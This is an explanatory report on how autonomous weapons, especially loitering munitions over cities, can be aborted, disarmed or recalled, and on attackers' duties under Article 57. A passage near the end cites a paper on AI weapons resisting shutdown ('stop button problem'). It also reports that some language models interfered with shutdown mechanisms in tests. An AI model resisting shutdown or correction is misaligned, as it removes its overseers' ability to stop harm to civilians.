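# Emergency override and recovery of lethal autonomous weapons in densely populated areas

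## What an override is, and what retrieving a weapon means

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention. An override is any human action that changes or stops an activated weapon's programmed behaviour. Overrides matter most in towns and cities, where a weapon that goes wrong is usually close to civilians and someone must deal with whatever falls to the ground.

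A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives on it with the explosive it carries. Suppose a crew has sent one over a city to look for a truck-mounted rocket launcher. The software mistakes a plumber's van with pipes on its roof for the launcher, and the munition starts its dive. Someone watching the video sees a van with two people in it and has a few seconds to act. Whether anyone can still stop the munition is an engineering question. Whether the force that launched it had a duty to make stopping possible is a legal one. Military command rules determine who decides, whether that is the person at the screen, the commander who approved the mission or somebody higher up. The answers need not agree. For example, a munition may have a stop function that no law required, or an officer may have the authority to halt an attack but no working radio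 link to the munition.

A recent case comes close to the invented example of the van. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, one of them a 19-year-old student. *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026) summarises what Ukrainian officers and specialists who examined the wreck told the *New York Times*. They said that operators had directed the drone towards the station, but that it chose its own target over the last stretch, using software reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks. It then failed to get round a nearby building and blew up short of the tanks. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these are the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the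 loop.

### The human and the loop

States have not agreed on what counts as an autonomous weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) notes that international forums share no definition, although delegates in Geneva have a working characterisation. Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the term's meaning as still in dispute. The usual reference point is the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Human Rights Watch (2023) observed that this definition is almost word for word the same as in the 2012 version, which the 2023 directive replaced.

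People in the field classify weapons by the human's role in the "loop" of finding, choosing and striking a target. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only targets a person has selected. With a human on the loop, the weapon acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody intervenes after activation.

Sources differ on whether supervised, or on-the-loop, weapons count as autonomous. The Congressional Research Service puts them in a separate category. The directive's definition, quoted in DefenseScoop (2023), includes "operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems". The directive's definition makes more sense here because it depends on what the weapon can do unaided, which is the same whether or not someone is watching. It also covers the weapons for which an override matters most, since supervising a weapon requires being able to intervene.

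These labels describe who selects the target. Readers often confuse this with whether anyone can stop the weapon, which is a separate question. With a "fire and forget" guided missile, a person picks the target and the missile does the rest, so the Congressional Research Service classes it as semi-autonomous, with a human in the loop. Yet the missile may accept no commands after launch. A loitering munition that finds its own targets is more autonomous, but it can be easier to stop if it carries a radio through which its crew can call off a dive.

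A weapon's label can also change during a flight. If a munition has a human on the loop, that human is in practice out of the loop while the radio link is down, even though they are still sitting at the screen, perhaps looking at a frozen picture.

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) lists four functions of a weapon: trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. Each can be automatic or manual independently of the others. The paper's example is the Samsung SGR-1, a sentry gun that detects targets by itself but leaves the trigger to a person. An override has to act on the right function. To spare the van, the operator must either block the trigger or take over the steering. Updating the target list may change nothing once the dive has begun.

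Firlej and Taeihagh also distinguish direct control, such as an operator's power to overrule the machine's decision, from indirect control, which is the trust that people can place in how the machine performs. An override is a form of direct control, while testing a target-recognition program on ten thousand pictures of vans belongs to indirect control. An army may cite good testing to justify leaving out a stop function. In some settings this argument has force, because a weapon that rarely picks the wrong target needs to be stopped less often. But tests cover only the situations that the testers thought of, which may not include the pipes on the plumber's roof.

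### Misfire, wrongful engagement and loss of control

The Pentagon's 2012 directive, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, attributed failures to many causes, including human error, malfunctions, coding errors, degraded communications, jamming, decoys and unexpected situations on the battlefield. For anyone trying to stop a weapon, what has failed matters more than why, because it determines which remedy can work.

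A misfire is a failure of the weapon's mechanism, such as a fuze that doesn't function or functions too soon, a fin that jams, or a motor that cuts out above a roof. (Soldiers often use the word more narrowly, for a round that fails to fire.) An override is a poor remedy for a misfire because the broken part may be the one needed to carry out the command. A munition with a jammed fin, for example, will keep falling even if an operator orders it to climb away. Protection has to come from sound design and fuzes that stay safe when something breaks, and, after a crash, from people who know how to handle explosives.

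A wrongful engagement is an attack on a person or object that may not lawfully be attacked, or that the commander did not intend to attack. The van is a clear example. The weapon's camera, fins and warhead all work, but it is heading for the wrong target. An override can do the most good here, because a working weapon will carry out a stop command. The harder part is having a person notice the mistake in time. An automatic check that halts the attack when the software's confidence drops will not save the van if the software has matched it to a launcher with high confidence.

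The closest American term is "unintended engagement". DefenceTalk quotes the 2012 wording, which covers force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to target. It therefore leaves out wrongful attacks that are intended, such as when a commander deliberately sends a munition against a legally protected ambulance. This matters for who decides on an override, because the commander who wants such an attack also has the most authority to stop it.

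Loss of control means that the operator's commands no longer reach the weapon. Engineers call it a lost link when the weapon and operator cannot exchange signals. Jamming, distance, a hill or a dead battery in the ground station can cause it. The weapon may still be in perfect order and may even be diving on the right target, but nobody can correct it if it is not. It must therefore be programmed before launch with a rule for what to do when it receives no signal. A Department of Defense text, since replaced, contained one such rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. If communications degraded or failed, the weapon was not to select and engage targets that an authorised person had not already chosen.

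A single real event can involve several of these failures. The Zaporizhzhia drone missed because it could not steer around a building, which is a failure of the mechanism. Whether the strike was also a wrongful engagement depends on what its operators intended and whether the station was a lawful target. The Insider reports that Ukrainian investigators found no remote-control antennas on Russian drones with this kind of computing module, and took this as one sign that the drones operated autonomously. If the Zaporizhzhia drone also had none, its operators gave up control of the final approach at launch rather than losing it later, and better training or a better chain of command would not have let them call off the attack.

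### Ways of stopping

Four terms describe how an attack can end early. They differ in what becomes of the weapon.

An abort is an override that cancels one attack while the weapon stays in operation. The munition pulls out of its dive over the van, climbs and resumes circling. This is the least drastic choice and the most attractive one for a force that still wants to find the launcher. But the munition is still armed, over the same street and running the same software, so it may match the same outline and dive again a minute later unless the operator tells it to ignore the van.

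Deactivation is an override that ends the weapon's ability to attack the van or anything else. The operator might lock the fuze so that the warhead cannot fire, or shut down the targeting software for good. The munition remains a heavy object in the air, carrying explosive and a battery or fuel, and it drops unless it can still glide or fly somewhere.

Recall is an order to a working weapon to break off and return or land. It requires the most of the weapon, which needs enough energy for the trip home, working navigation, and a way to land without setting off the warhead. A munition designed for a one-way flight may have none of these. Recall is realistic while the weapon is still circling. Once the dive has started, the operator has to abort it first and can recall the weapon only if the abort succeeds.

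Self-neutralisation is a built-in mechanism that makes a weapon harmless without a human command, for example after a set time, so it is not an override. It works without a radio link, which makes it the natural backstop for loss of control. But a timer runs regardless of what the weapon is about to hit. If it is set to thirty minutes of flight and the munition dives in the tenth minute, it does not protect anyone in the street, though it may still protect whoever finds the munition unexploded the next morning. Some weapons instead destroy themselves by exploding, which leaves no live warhead behind but endangers people below if it happens above a busy road.

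Abort, deactivation and recall must all be ordered by the latest abort time, which is the last moment when a stop command can still prevent the strike. For the diving munition, this comes before impact because the signal takes time to travel and the aircraft needs room to turn, so a command sent half a second before the explosion is probably too late.

### Calling a weapon back and picking it up

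"Retrieving" a weapon can mean either recall or recovery. In a recall, a working weapon returns on its operator's order. Recovery means taking physical possession of a weapon, its explosive and its data after it has stopped, crashed or failed to explode.

Recall happens by radio during the flight, and the crew that launched the munition usually does it. Recovery happens on the ground hours or days later, when the crew may be far away. If the munition comes down in a city the enemy holds, residents, police, firefighters or the enemy's own specialists will reach it first, so an army with full authority to recall a weapon may have no way to recover it.

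Recall and recovery also differ in purpose, since recall prevents harm from a weapon that still works, while recovery removes a hazard and secures evidence. Much of what outsiders know about autonomous Russian drones comes from wrecks. According to The Insider, researchers told the *New York Times* that the data on a recovered module was unencrypted and included images of the terrain and code showing which categories of object the system could recognise and attack. The American chipmaker Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the module was one of its own, a civilian product that costs a few hundred dollars.

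In the case of the van, the munition's memory might show how the software classified the vehicle and whether a stop command ever arrived. But for safety, a disposal team that finds a live warhead in a stairwell may want to blow it up where it lies, which would also destroy the memory.

### What a city changes

Dense population makes each of these tasks harder. The Explosive Weapons Monitor, a civil society research project, defines a populated area as any concentration of civilians, "be it permanent or temporary", so the term covers a village on market day as well as a city centre.

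Action on Armed Violence (2026), a British research charity, counted 44,135 civilians killed or injured by explosive weapons in populated areas in 2025. Civilians made up 96 per cent of all casualties in those areas, against 31 per cent elsewhere. The charity relies on English-language news reports, which miss many incidents and may record civilian victims in towns more fully than dead soldiers, so its total is probably too low and it may somewhat overstate the gap between the two percentages. The figures cover bombs, shells and missiles of every kind, and autonomous weapons have caused very few of these casualties so far. They show that an explosive that misses its target in a populated area, or hits the wrong one, is likely to hit civilians. The United Nations' *Protection of civilians in armed conflict* (2026) calls the increased use of drones to deliver explosives in urban areas a worrying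 trend.

Civilians are close to almost every target, so a small error can kill them. The Zaporizhzhia drone exploded only a short way from its target. In open country, the same miss might have damaged only a field.

A street that was empty when the munition locked on may fill with people before it arrives, as a bus stops or a shop door opens. An operator may therefore need to stop an attack that was right when it began, even though the target is a real rocket launcher and the software has made no mistake. The munition may also switch targets. If the launcher passes behind a block of flats and a van comes out on the other side, the munition may follow the van instead, and the operator has to notice the change on a small, shaky picture.

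Buildings also interfere with radio signals, because concrete and steel weaken them and walls reflect them. A munition at height may have a clear path to its operator, but buildings block that path as it dives below the rooflines. The link therefore tends to be worst in the last seconds, when a stop command is most urgent. A second aircraft relaying the signal from above can help if it is in the right place.

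A stopped weapon also has to come down somewhere. Over farmland or sea, a designer can simply have it cut its motor and fall in an emergency. Over a city, a munition that turns away from the van comes down on a roof, a playground or the next car, unless someone has picked out a river or a closed yard beforehand and the munition can still reach it. If the warhead survives the fall unexploded, it may lie on a balcony or in a lift shaft until someone finds it. The finder is often a child, and the United Nations reports that explosive ordnance continues to harm children disproportionately.

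## How a weapon can be stopped after launch: the engineering

Stopping a weapon in flight takes five steps, all of which must succeed. Somebody notices that the attack is going wrong, a person decides to stop it, a command goes out by radio and passes a check that it is genuine, the weapon carries out the command, and the weapon reaches a state where it can't hurt anyone.

In the case of the munition diving on the plumber's van, the operator has to notice that the pipes on the roof are pipes. Software can do some of this work. *Multimode unmanned aerial vehicle*, a patent from AeroVironment, the American maker of the Switchblade loitering munitions, describes a drone that breaks off automatically when its camera picture changes by more than a set amount. A bus pulling up beside the van might trigger this, but the pipes would not, because they were in the picture from the start.

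The operator's command to stop the weapon travels over a data link. Janes' *Switchblade 600 loitering missile to equip US Naval Special Warfare craft* describes the link on the larger Switchblade as encrypted with AES-256, a standard cipher with a 256-bit key. Together with a check on the sender, encryption keeps outsiders from commanding the munition, but it also prevents a ground station loaded with the wrong key from stopping its own weapon.

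The receiver then passes the command to the autopilot, which moves the fins and speeds up the motor. Designers can easily neglect what happens after the munition pulls out of its dive. The override is complete only when the munition has landed safely, can no longer explode or is back under firm control.

*Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for companies that launch rockets, calculates how long an abort takes by adding up the delays from hardware, software, communication and people. The total includes the time until the abort takes effect, for example when thrust reaches zero. Hardware usually accounts for less than a second. The human delay is usually the largest and is also very uncertain, and safety officers tend to take longer when the vehicle appeared to be working normally until it failed. People supervising an autonomous weapon could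 be similarly slow to stop a wrongful engagement, in which the munition flies normally all the way to the wrong target.

The FAA wants operators to measure the human delay in simulated malfunctions, starting when the display shows that the rocket has crossed a limit. With the van, no display alerts the operator to the mistake, so the operator has to find it in the picture, which adds time to the delay the FAA measures.

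### The time condition

A stop prevents the strike only if the first four steps together take less time than remains before impact:

time to notice + time to decide + time to send + time to obey < distance to target ÷ speed

Suppose a munition is mistakenly diving towards a van at 40 metres per second. In this illustrative case, the operator needs 9 seconds to notice the mistake and 8 to decide, sending and checking the command takes 2, and the munition needs 3 to pull out, for a total of 22 seconds. If the mistake becomes visible when the munition is 1,200 metres from the van, 30 seconds remain and the stop succeeds with 8 seconds to spare. At 600 metres, only 15 seconds remain, and the munition hits the van while the operator is still deciding.

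The break-even distance is 880 metres. The latest abort time comes much later in the dive, because an operator who has already decided needs only 5 seconds for the command to be sent and obeyed, during which the munition travels 200 metres. Between 880 and 200 metres, the munition can still be turned, but not by an operator who has only just begun to look.

The margin shrinks quickly as speed increases. AeroVironment's *Switchblade 600 Block 2* lists a loitering speed of 113 kilometres per hour and a sprint speed of 185, or about 31 and 51 metres per second. A munition sprinting from 1,200 metres away arrives in a little over 23 seconds, so the same 22-second sequence finishes only about one second before impact.

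Planning around the average time also understates how often a stop will fail. Suppose the sequence takes 22 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 5 seconds. If the times follow a bell curve, the sequence overruns the 30-second limit about one time in eighteen, and against the sprinting munition it overruns almost two times in five. Very slow human responses tend to be more common than a bell curve predicts, so a system designed for the average operator will miss more stops than the average suggests.

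AeroVironment's patent gives much shorter times, allowing the operator 0.5 to 1.5 seconds and placing the point of no escape about two to three seconds before impact. At the patent's flying speeds of 50 to 120 knots, that point is between 50 and 185 metres from the target. These figures describe possible versions of a design. The time allowed for the operator suits someone who already has doubts and a thumb near the button, but it leaves almost no time to work out what the object on the roof is.

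In the patent, the dive begins two to thirty seconds before the closest approach. Most dives in that range are shorter than 22 seconds, which would require the operator to start checking the target while the munition was still circling.

Speeding up the machine helps little. In the example, halving the time it takes to send and execute the stop command saves only 2.5 of 22 seconds. A slower approach, a longer dive, or a pause for a second look before the dive would each add more time than that. A later section covers experiments on how fast people really react.

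### Designs for stopping

A munition with wings, a motor and charge left in its battery can abort its final dive and climb away, a maneuver called a wave-off. In some versions of AeroVironment's patent, the aircraft can still pull about 2 to 2.5 times the acceleration of gravity at the last possible point of abort, and it keeps enough energy in reserve to return to its search pattern and dive again. A guided bomb cannot wave off because its fins can only shift where it hits the ground, within an area that shrinks as it falls.

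AeroVironment (2020) advertises that its Switchblades can wave off an attack "within seconds of impact" and then re-engage on command. The reference page *AeroVironment Switchblade* puts the limit for the smaller Switchblade 300 at a few seconds before impact. Both descriptions are consistent with the patent's two to three seconds. The mechanism is plausible and the manufacturer has sold it for years, but these sources do not show how often a wave-off succeeds when a tired crew attempts one over a real street.

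A wave-off matters more as the munition does more of its own targeting. The Switchblade 600 Block 2 combines a wave-off capability with software that detects and classifies people, vehicles, aircraft and ships. With such software, a wave-off is the natural way for a human on the loop to correct a mistake without losing the weapon.

Test ranges use flight termination systems to end the flight of a missile, rocket or drone that strays, usually destroying the vehicle. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025) sets common rules for American military test ranges. The onboard system must receive a valid "arm" command before it will accept a "terminate" command, and termination cannot be reversed once it begins. No single failure may prevent the system from working, and it must keep working when the vehicle's other systems break down. It may cut the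 thrust, burst the fuel tanks or set an aircraft's control surfaces so that it can no longer glide. The council notes that, for aircraft, setting the control surfaces may be preferable to using explosives.

All this is meant to bring the wreckage down inside a known hazard area, which a range can clear of people before the test. Nobody has cleared the streets around the plumber's van, so a flight termination system borrowed from a test range would carry out the first four steps very well but could still fail at the fifth. Its engineering practices are still worth copying, especially the separation of the stop mechanism from everything else on board.

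Limits on time and area can stop a weapon without a radio command. On some ranges, an onboard computer compares the vehicle's position with preset boundaries and ends the flight if the vehicle crosses one. The Range Commanders Council requires at least two independent tracking sources for this, so that the computer does not rely on a single satellite receiver that may be faulty. According to Firlej and Taeihagh, the 2012 American weapons directive similarly required a weapon to end an engagement or request further human input if it could not complete the engagement as its operators intended.

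A boundary can keep a munition out of the hospital district, but it does not protect a van inside the permitted area. The FAA has a variant that is more useful for cities, called a conditional limit. Before a rocket passes over populated land, the safety system checks measurements such as pressure, acceleration and direction against expected ranges, and ends the flight there if the rocket fails the check. A munition could undergo a similar check of its link, navigation and fuze at a river on the edge of town, where stopping it would do far less harm than stopping it two minutes later above a tram.

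Fuze safing prevents the warhead from exploding but leaves the aircraft flying. Teledyne FLIR (2024) says the fuzing system on its Rogue 1, a small munition that takes off and lands vertically, permits safe recovery and re-use. According to a company official quoted in Shephard Media's *Teledyne FLIR white paper provides guidance on reusable loitering munitions* (2025), the operator can disarm the mechanical fuze during or after the flight, and a visual indicator shows when it is safe to approach the landed aircraft. This is useful in a city because the crew can deactivate the warhead, recall the aircraft and pick it up. The indicator works for an aircraft that has landed properly, but a disposal team would be unwise to rely on it after a crash.

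The remaining designs need no command at all. The Switchblade 300 can loiter for around 20 minutes, and if it has found no target when the battery runs down, destruction in flight is possible. Some landmines scattered from aircraft or by artillery work more quietly. They depend on a battery for their fuze, and when the battery dies the fuze can no longer fire, though the explosive remains. (A treaty on mines limits how often such mechanisms may fail; the next section gives the figures.)

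### When the link is lost

Five rules for a lost link are in common discussion, and each can injure people in a city in its own way.

| Rule on lost link | What the munition does | Main danger over a city |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Carries on with its search or completes its attack | Nobody can correct a wrong target |
| Circle | Holds its position and waits for the link | It uses up the energy it needs to reach a safe place |
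| Return | Flies back to the crew or to a preset landing place | It carries a live warhead over more streets and may arrive still armed |
| Ditch | Steers for a river or closed yard chosen before launch | The place may be out of reach or may have filled with people |
| Self-destruct | Explodes in the air | Fragments fall on whoever is below |

In AeroVironment's patent, the onboard computer can respond to a loss of contact by keeping the aircraft in its current mode or switching it to another. In the patent's example, an aircraft that loses contact during its final dive completes the dive and delivers its payload without further input. The patent does not establish which setting any Switchblade in service uses.

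An army has a reason to set a munition to continue its attack after losing its link. The link is worst below the rooflines, so a rule that aborted every attack at the first gap would stop many valid attacks. It would also reward jamming, since the enemy could protect a real rocket launcher by cutting the link. But if the munition continues without a link, the operator can no longer stop it during the part of the dive when a mistake is easiest to see.

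A US Army briefing by Fornoff lists unsafe returns to base among the hazards of unmanned systems, along with lost communications and a machine whose state nobody can determine. Not knowing the machine's state causes most of the difficulty, because a ground crew that stops receiving data cannot tell whether the vehicle is flying normally with a broken transmitter or is out of control.

Under the FAA's approach, losing a rocket's tracking data starts a countdown whose length depends on what the rocket was doing at that moment. Unless the data returns, the safety system ends the flight before the rocket could reach a place where it would endanger people. If the rocket is already endangering a populated area when the data fails, the FAA advises waiting until a normally flying rocket would have passed beyond it. To guard against false alarms, the Range Commanders Council allows engineers to connect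 two receivers so that neither ends the flight while the other still has a signal.

The FAA's advice to wait does not apply directly, because a loitering munition stays over the populated area that a rocket would leave behind. Designers can still use a countdown. A munition that is only searching can climb, circle for a minute in case the link comes back, and then fly to a chosen ditching site while it still has enough energy to get there. A munition that loses contact early in a dive can pull up, and may recover the signal as it rises above the roofs. In the last two or three seconds of the dive, the munition can no longer turn away, so the rule for lost contact makes no difference.

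### When stopping does more harm than continuing

Turning a munition away from one group of people may send it towards another. The FAA's rule for rockets is that an abort should never put the public at more risk than letting the flight continue. For a weapon, that comparison must also count the harm the strike itself would cause.

Suppose the operator thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the target is a van with two civilians in it and a 30 per cent chance that it is the launcher. Suppose also that the explosion would kill an average of 0.5 bystanders in either case. Continuing would then kill an expected 0.7 × 2 + 0.5 = 1.9 civilians.

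The operator can cut the motor, but the munition would fall into a market street. If the warhead has an even chance of exploding there and an explosion would kill ten people, a successful stop results in 5 expected deaths. If the command works 80 per cent of the time and the dive otherwise continues unchanged, with 1.9 expected deaths, ordering the stop results in 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1.9 = 4.38 expected deaths, more than twice as many as doing nothing.

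If the operator can instead order a wave-off followed by a flight to a closed yard, where the expected number of deaths is 0.2, then giving the order results in 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1.9 = 0.54 expected deaths. This reverses the answer, even though only the place where the munition ends up has changed and the van, the street and the reliability of the command are the same as before.

If a failed stop command leaves the dive unchanged, the command's reliability affects the size of the benefit or harm but not whether stopping is the better choice. A stop that only partly works, such as a turn that begins and then stalls, could change that choice. With the yard available, such failures would have to kill almost nine people on average before the wave-off became the worse option. Designers should still count these partial failures, and the FAA requires launch companies to include failed aborts in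 their risk estimates.

Nobody can do this calculation during a dive, and its inputs are rough. When judging whether an abort still serves a purpose, the FAA disregards any reduction in expected casualties smaller than a factor of two, because analysts cannot know exactly where people are or how a vehicle will break up. An operator with ten seconds and a shaky picture knows even less. It makes more sense to do the calculation before launch, when planners can choose ditching sites and decide which kind of stop the button will trigger over each part of the city. The FAA also advises setting the limit at the point where an abort would do the least harm, rather than the last point where it would be tolerable.

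The comparison counts only civilian deaths, not the military value of destroying a real launcher. It also does not settle whether an attacker may lawfully continue a strike that looks wrong merely because stopping it would also be dangerous.

### Two stop mechanisms and two hundred weapons

A designer can add a second mechanism in case a stop command fails. Suppose a wave-off command fails one time in 20, and so does a separate circuit that disarms the fuze. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or one in 400.

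Even under the favourable assumption, each weapon has a 0.25 per cent chance of failing to respond to either command. Across 200 weapons that each need stopping once, the expected number of failures is 0.5. The chance that at least one weapon cannot be stopped is 1 − 0.9975²⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent.

The assumption that the two stopping mechanisms fail independently is usually wrong. Both may draw on the same battery, receive signals through the same antenna or run on the same processor. NASA's *Reliability Considerations for Launch Vehicle Command Destruct Systems* lists two receivers for each space shuttle booster but only one device for arming the explosive charges, so the second receiver is no help if that device is stuck.

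Suppose a shared fault disables both mechanisms once in a hundred attempts, and each mechanism also fails on its own four times in a hundred. Each still fails about one time in twenty, so testing them separately would give much the same results as before. But the chance that both fail is now 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.04 × 0.04, or about 0.0116, which is more than four times what it would be if the failures were independent. Among 200 weapons, the expected number on which both mechanisms fail rises to 2.3, and the chance of at least one such failure rises to about 90 per cent.

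That last figure assumes that the shared fault occurs in each weapon separately, as a bad solder joint would. A software error may be present in all 200. If there is a 1 per cent chance that such an error exists and blocks every stop, the average is still 2.3 failures, but the chance of any failure falls to about 28 per cent. That includes a 1 per cent chance that all 200 weapons fail to stop. An army could use such weapons for a long time without trouble and conclude that the stop works.

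Improving either mechanism on its own cannot bring the joint failure rate below the 1 per cent caused by the shared fault. The Range Commanders Council therefore asks that duplicate parts be mounted apart and facing different directions where space allows, so that one shock does not break both. Each must also have its own power source. Duplicate systems that make their own termination decisions must have no credible software fault in common, and the council suggests an independent circuit that ends the flight if the processors stop working normally.

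The council's target is a reliability of at least 0.999, with 95 per cent statistical confidence. Demonstrating that by trials alone would take almost 3,000 consecutive stops without a failure. The council instead accepts compliance with its design rules, extensive component testing and checks of the whole system before flight. If 200 weapons that exactly met the target were all commanded to stop, the chance of at least one failure would be about 18 per cent. Small, cheap munitions may not have room for this much equipment, and the standard relaxes its requirement for physical duplication on some tactical vehicles.

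### A channel that others can use

An enemy may attack any command link, either by jamming it so that the stop command never arrives or by trying to send false commands. Fornoff's briefing lists both jamming and enemy takeover as hazards. Encryption helps against false commands but does not help a real command get through jamming. A later section covers how overrides perform under jamming in current wars.

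Friendly forces can send a false stop command by accident. On 29 March 1999 the US Air Force lost a Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, over California. NASA's *Inadvertent activation of a flight termination system (FTS)* (1999) records that the aircraft was working normally when it received both the arm and the destruct commands from a range not involved in its flight. FlightGlobal traced the signal to Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. The rules required crews to co-ordinate frequencies only within one training area, but the drone flew so high that it could pick up signals from another. According to Time's *The Pentagon Capers*, a second Air Force team more than 100 miles away had been testing the termination command while preparing for another Global Hawk test. The $45 million aircraft shut down its engine, erased its classified data and set its flaps for a spiral into the desert.

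The system worked as designed. Requiring two commands in sequence gave no protection because the other team sent both, and the crew could not reverse the termination. Over a city, a mistaken termination can drop an aircraft on somebody, whereas the result of a mistaken wave-off is a missed attack. That is a reason to prefer stops the crew can reverse for as long as time allows, and to reserve irrevocable termination for weapons that no longer respond to anything else.

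### A coded switch, and software that resists

*Humanitarian Algorithms* (Musandu, 2014), by an independent researcher in Nairobi, proposes a safety switch inside the weapon. Each time the weapon senses a target, it generates a coded key from its sensor data. The key is mainly a structured record of the time, the weapon's identity, the target's features and a label such as hostile, friendly or neutral. It then triggers one of fourteen rules, which may permit the attack, forbid it, refer it to a human, disarm the weapon or destroy it. For example, one rule aborts an attack when a supposed bomber turns out to be a toddler playing marbles.

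The proposal usefully requires the weapon to keep producing new keys until the attack ends, so an early classification is never final, and the stored keys would help investigators afterwards. But the switch relies on the same sensors as the targeting, so in the reliability calculation the weapon and its safety switch have a common cause of failure. If the camera and software have labelled the van hostile, the key will carry the same label and the switch will let the attack proceed.

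The rules also conflict when the weapon can no longer move properly, because one rule disarms it and another destroys it. In such cases, Musandu has the command module cancel the conflicting actions and wait for another key. This is reasonable for a robot standing on the ground, but much less so for a munition falling towards a building. Musandu also concedes that tampering or deception could cause an attack. The paper only outlines what a switch might check, and includes no program code or test results.

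*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) argues that a weapon run by AI may resist shutdown if it treats the command as interference with its mission, which is known as the "stop button problem". In the paper's scenario, commanders recall a unit after a crisis has eased, but the system carries on because its objective is to defend "at all costs". The argument draws on a 2015 theoretical paper on corrigibility, the property of accepting correction. A system that chooses whatever best serves its goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it cannot reach the goal once it is off. Colijn and Podar offer no experiment of their own, but in laboratory tests since then, some large language models have interfered with shutdown mechanisms to finish a task.

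That evidence has little bearing on the software that manufacturers and investigators describe in current loitering munitions, which recognises categories of object and steers towards them. It does not make plans that take its operator into account, and an image classifier cannot work out that a radio command threatens its goal. The plumber is in danger because the software might apply the wrong label. The argument would start to apply if an army put a planning system in charge of a group of drones and let it decide whether to pass on a recall order.

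The obvious way to keep onboard software from blocking a stop command is a separate stop circuit, which test ranges already use. The circuit can cut the motor or lock the fuze by itself, but the munition needs working flight software to climb away from a target and find an empty yard. If only the circuit still works, the operator may be unable to stop the munition over a city without dropping it into a market street.

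## What the existing laws of war require in populated areas

Article 57 of *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires an attacker to call off or pause an attack once it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, as a hospital does. The attacker must also stop if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time, so it can stop being one between launch and impact.

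An operator who realises that the supposed rocket launcher on a van's roof is a bundle of pipes must end the attack. If the launcher is real but a bus pulls up beside it, the operator must judge whether the attack can continue. Civilian deaths alone do not make an attack unlawful, but the operator must stop if the expected deaths have become excessive compared with the military advantage of destroying one launcher.

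On 14 April 1999, during NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, its planners began to doubt that a convoy their aircraft had been attacking was military. They suspended the attacks for more than 20 minutes and sent a slower aircraft to look, then cancelled them when they learned that civilian vehicles were mixed in with the military ones. In another case, a pilot who had already launched a weapon at a radar noticed a church close by and steered the weapon into some woods. The duty to suspend or cancel an attack can thus apply to a munition already on its way, provided somebody can still guide it.

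### "Apparent" and "feasible"

At the conference that drafted the Protocol, Brazil wanted to replace "if it becomes apparent" with "if they perceive" in the duty to cancel or suspend an attack. It later explained that it took "apparent" to mean becoming aware. Sassòli and Quintin (2014), in *Active and Passive Precautions in Air and Missile Warfare*, similarly read the duty as binding an attacker who becomes fully aware during the attack that it is unlawful. In their reading, carelessness falls under a separate duty to verify the target.

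Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and it requires constant care to spare civilians throughout a military operation. A force that switches off its screens, so that nothing becomes apparent to the crew, is still bound by these duties. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a humanitarian organisation that works to promote and develop the laws of war. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper dated December 2025, it argues that attackers must keep gathering information up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack, and that orders given in advance are not enough by themselves.

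Operators are rarely certain what an object is. In the earlier calculation, the operator put the chance that it was a civilian van at 70 per cent, which falls short of full awareness. The Protocol requires attackers to presume, when in doubt, that an object normally used for civilian purposes, such as a house or school, is not contributing to military action. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the loop*, add that slight doubt does not rule out an attack; the doubt must be enough to make a reasonable attacker hesitate. A 70 per cent chance of killing a civilian would surely be enough, especially if a wave-off only means making another pass.

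The calculation also showed that stopping can be more dangerous than continuing, but Article 57 contains no exception for such cases. On Sassòli and Quintin's reasoning, an operator who knows that the target is a civilian van and lets the dive continue is deliberately attacking civilians. The duty of constant care then applies to how the operator stops the attack, and favours the closed yard over the market street. If the munition can fall only on the market street, the duty to stop the attack conflicts with the duty of constant care, and Article 57 does not rank them. The planners could have avoided this conflict by choosing another route or weapon.

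"Feasible" means practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances, both humanitarian and military. Schmitt and Thurnher judge feasibility by what a reasonable attacker would do. In their example, a reconnaissance drone could help an autonomous weapon find the right targets, but sending it is not feasible if the risk of losing it outweighs the benefit of better identification, or if it could save more civilians elsewhere. An army could use the same reasoning to refuse to fly a second aircraft over the city as a radio relay, but it would need a comparably strong reason.

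### Who has the duty

According to *The Conduct of Nuclear Hostilities*, 174 states are parties to the Protocol, including Russia and Ukraine. The United States, Israel, Turkey and Iran are not parties, but they must still follow customary law, which arises from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it.

Sassòli and Quintin find good evidence that the duty to cancel an attack is customary law. The US Air Force reproduced the Protocol's exact wording of the duty in a 1976 pamphlet, before states had adopted the Protocol. In Vietnam, American aircrews had instructions to bring their bombs home if they could not positively identify the target. After bombing a hospital in Grenada in 1983, the United States argued that its pilots could not have recognised the building. Sassòli and Quintin infer that the United States accepted that the pilots would have had to break off the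 attack if they had recognised it. The rules on precautions also apply in civil wars, according to both an ICRC study of customary law and a Harvard manual on air and missile warfare written by more cautious experts.

Article 57 of the treaty states that an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended", whereas the ICRC's formulation of the customary rule requires a party to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend it. The customary wording is therefore slightly more lenient toward an attacker who had no practical means of stopping.

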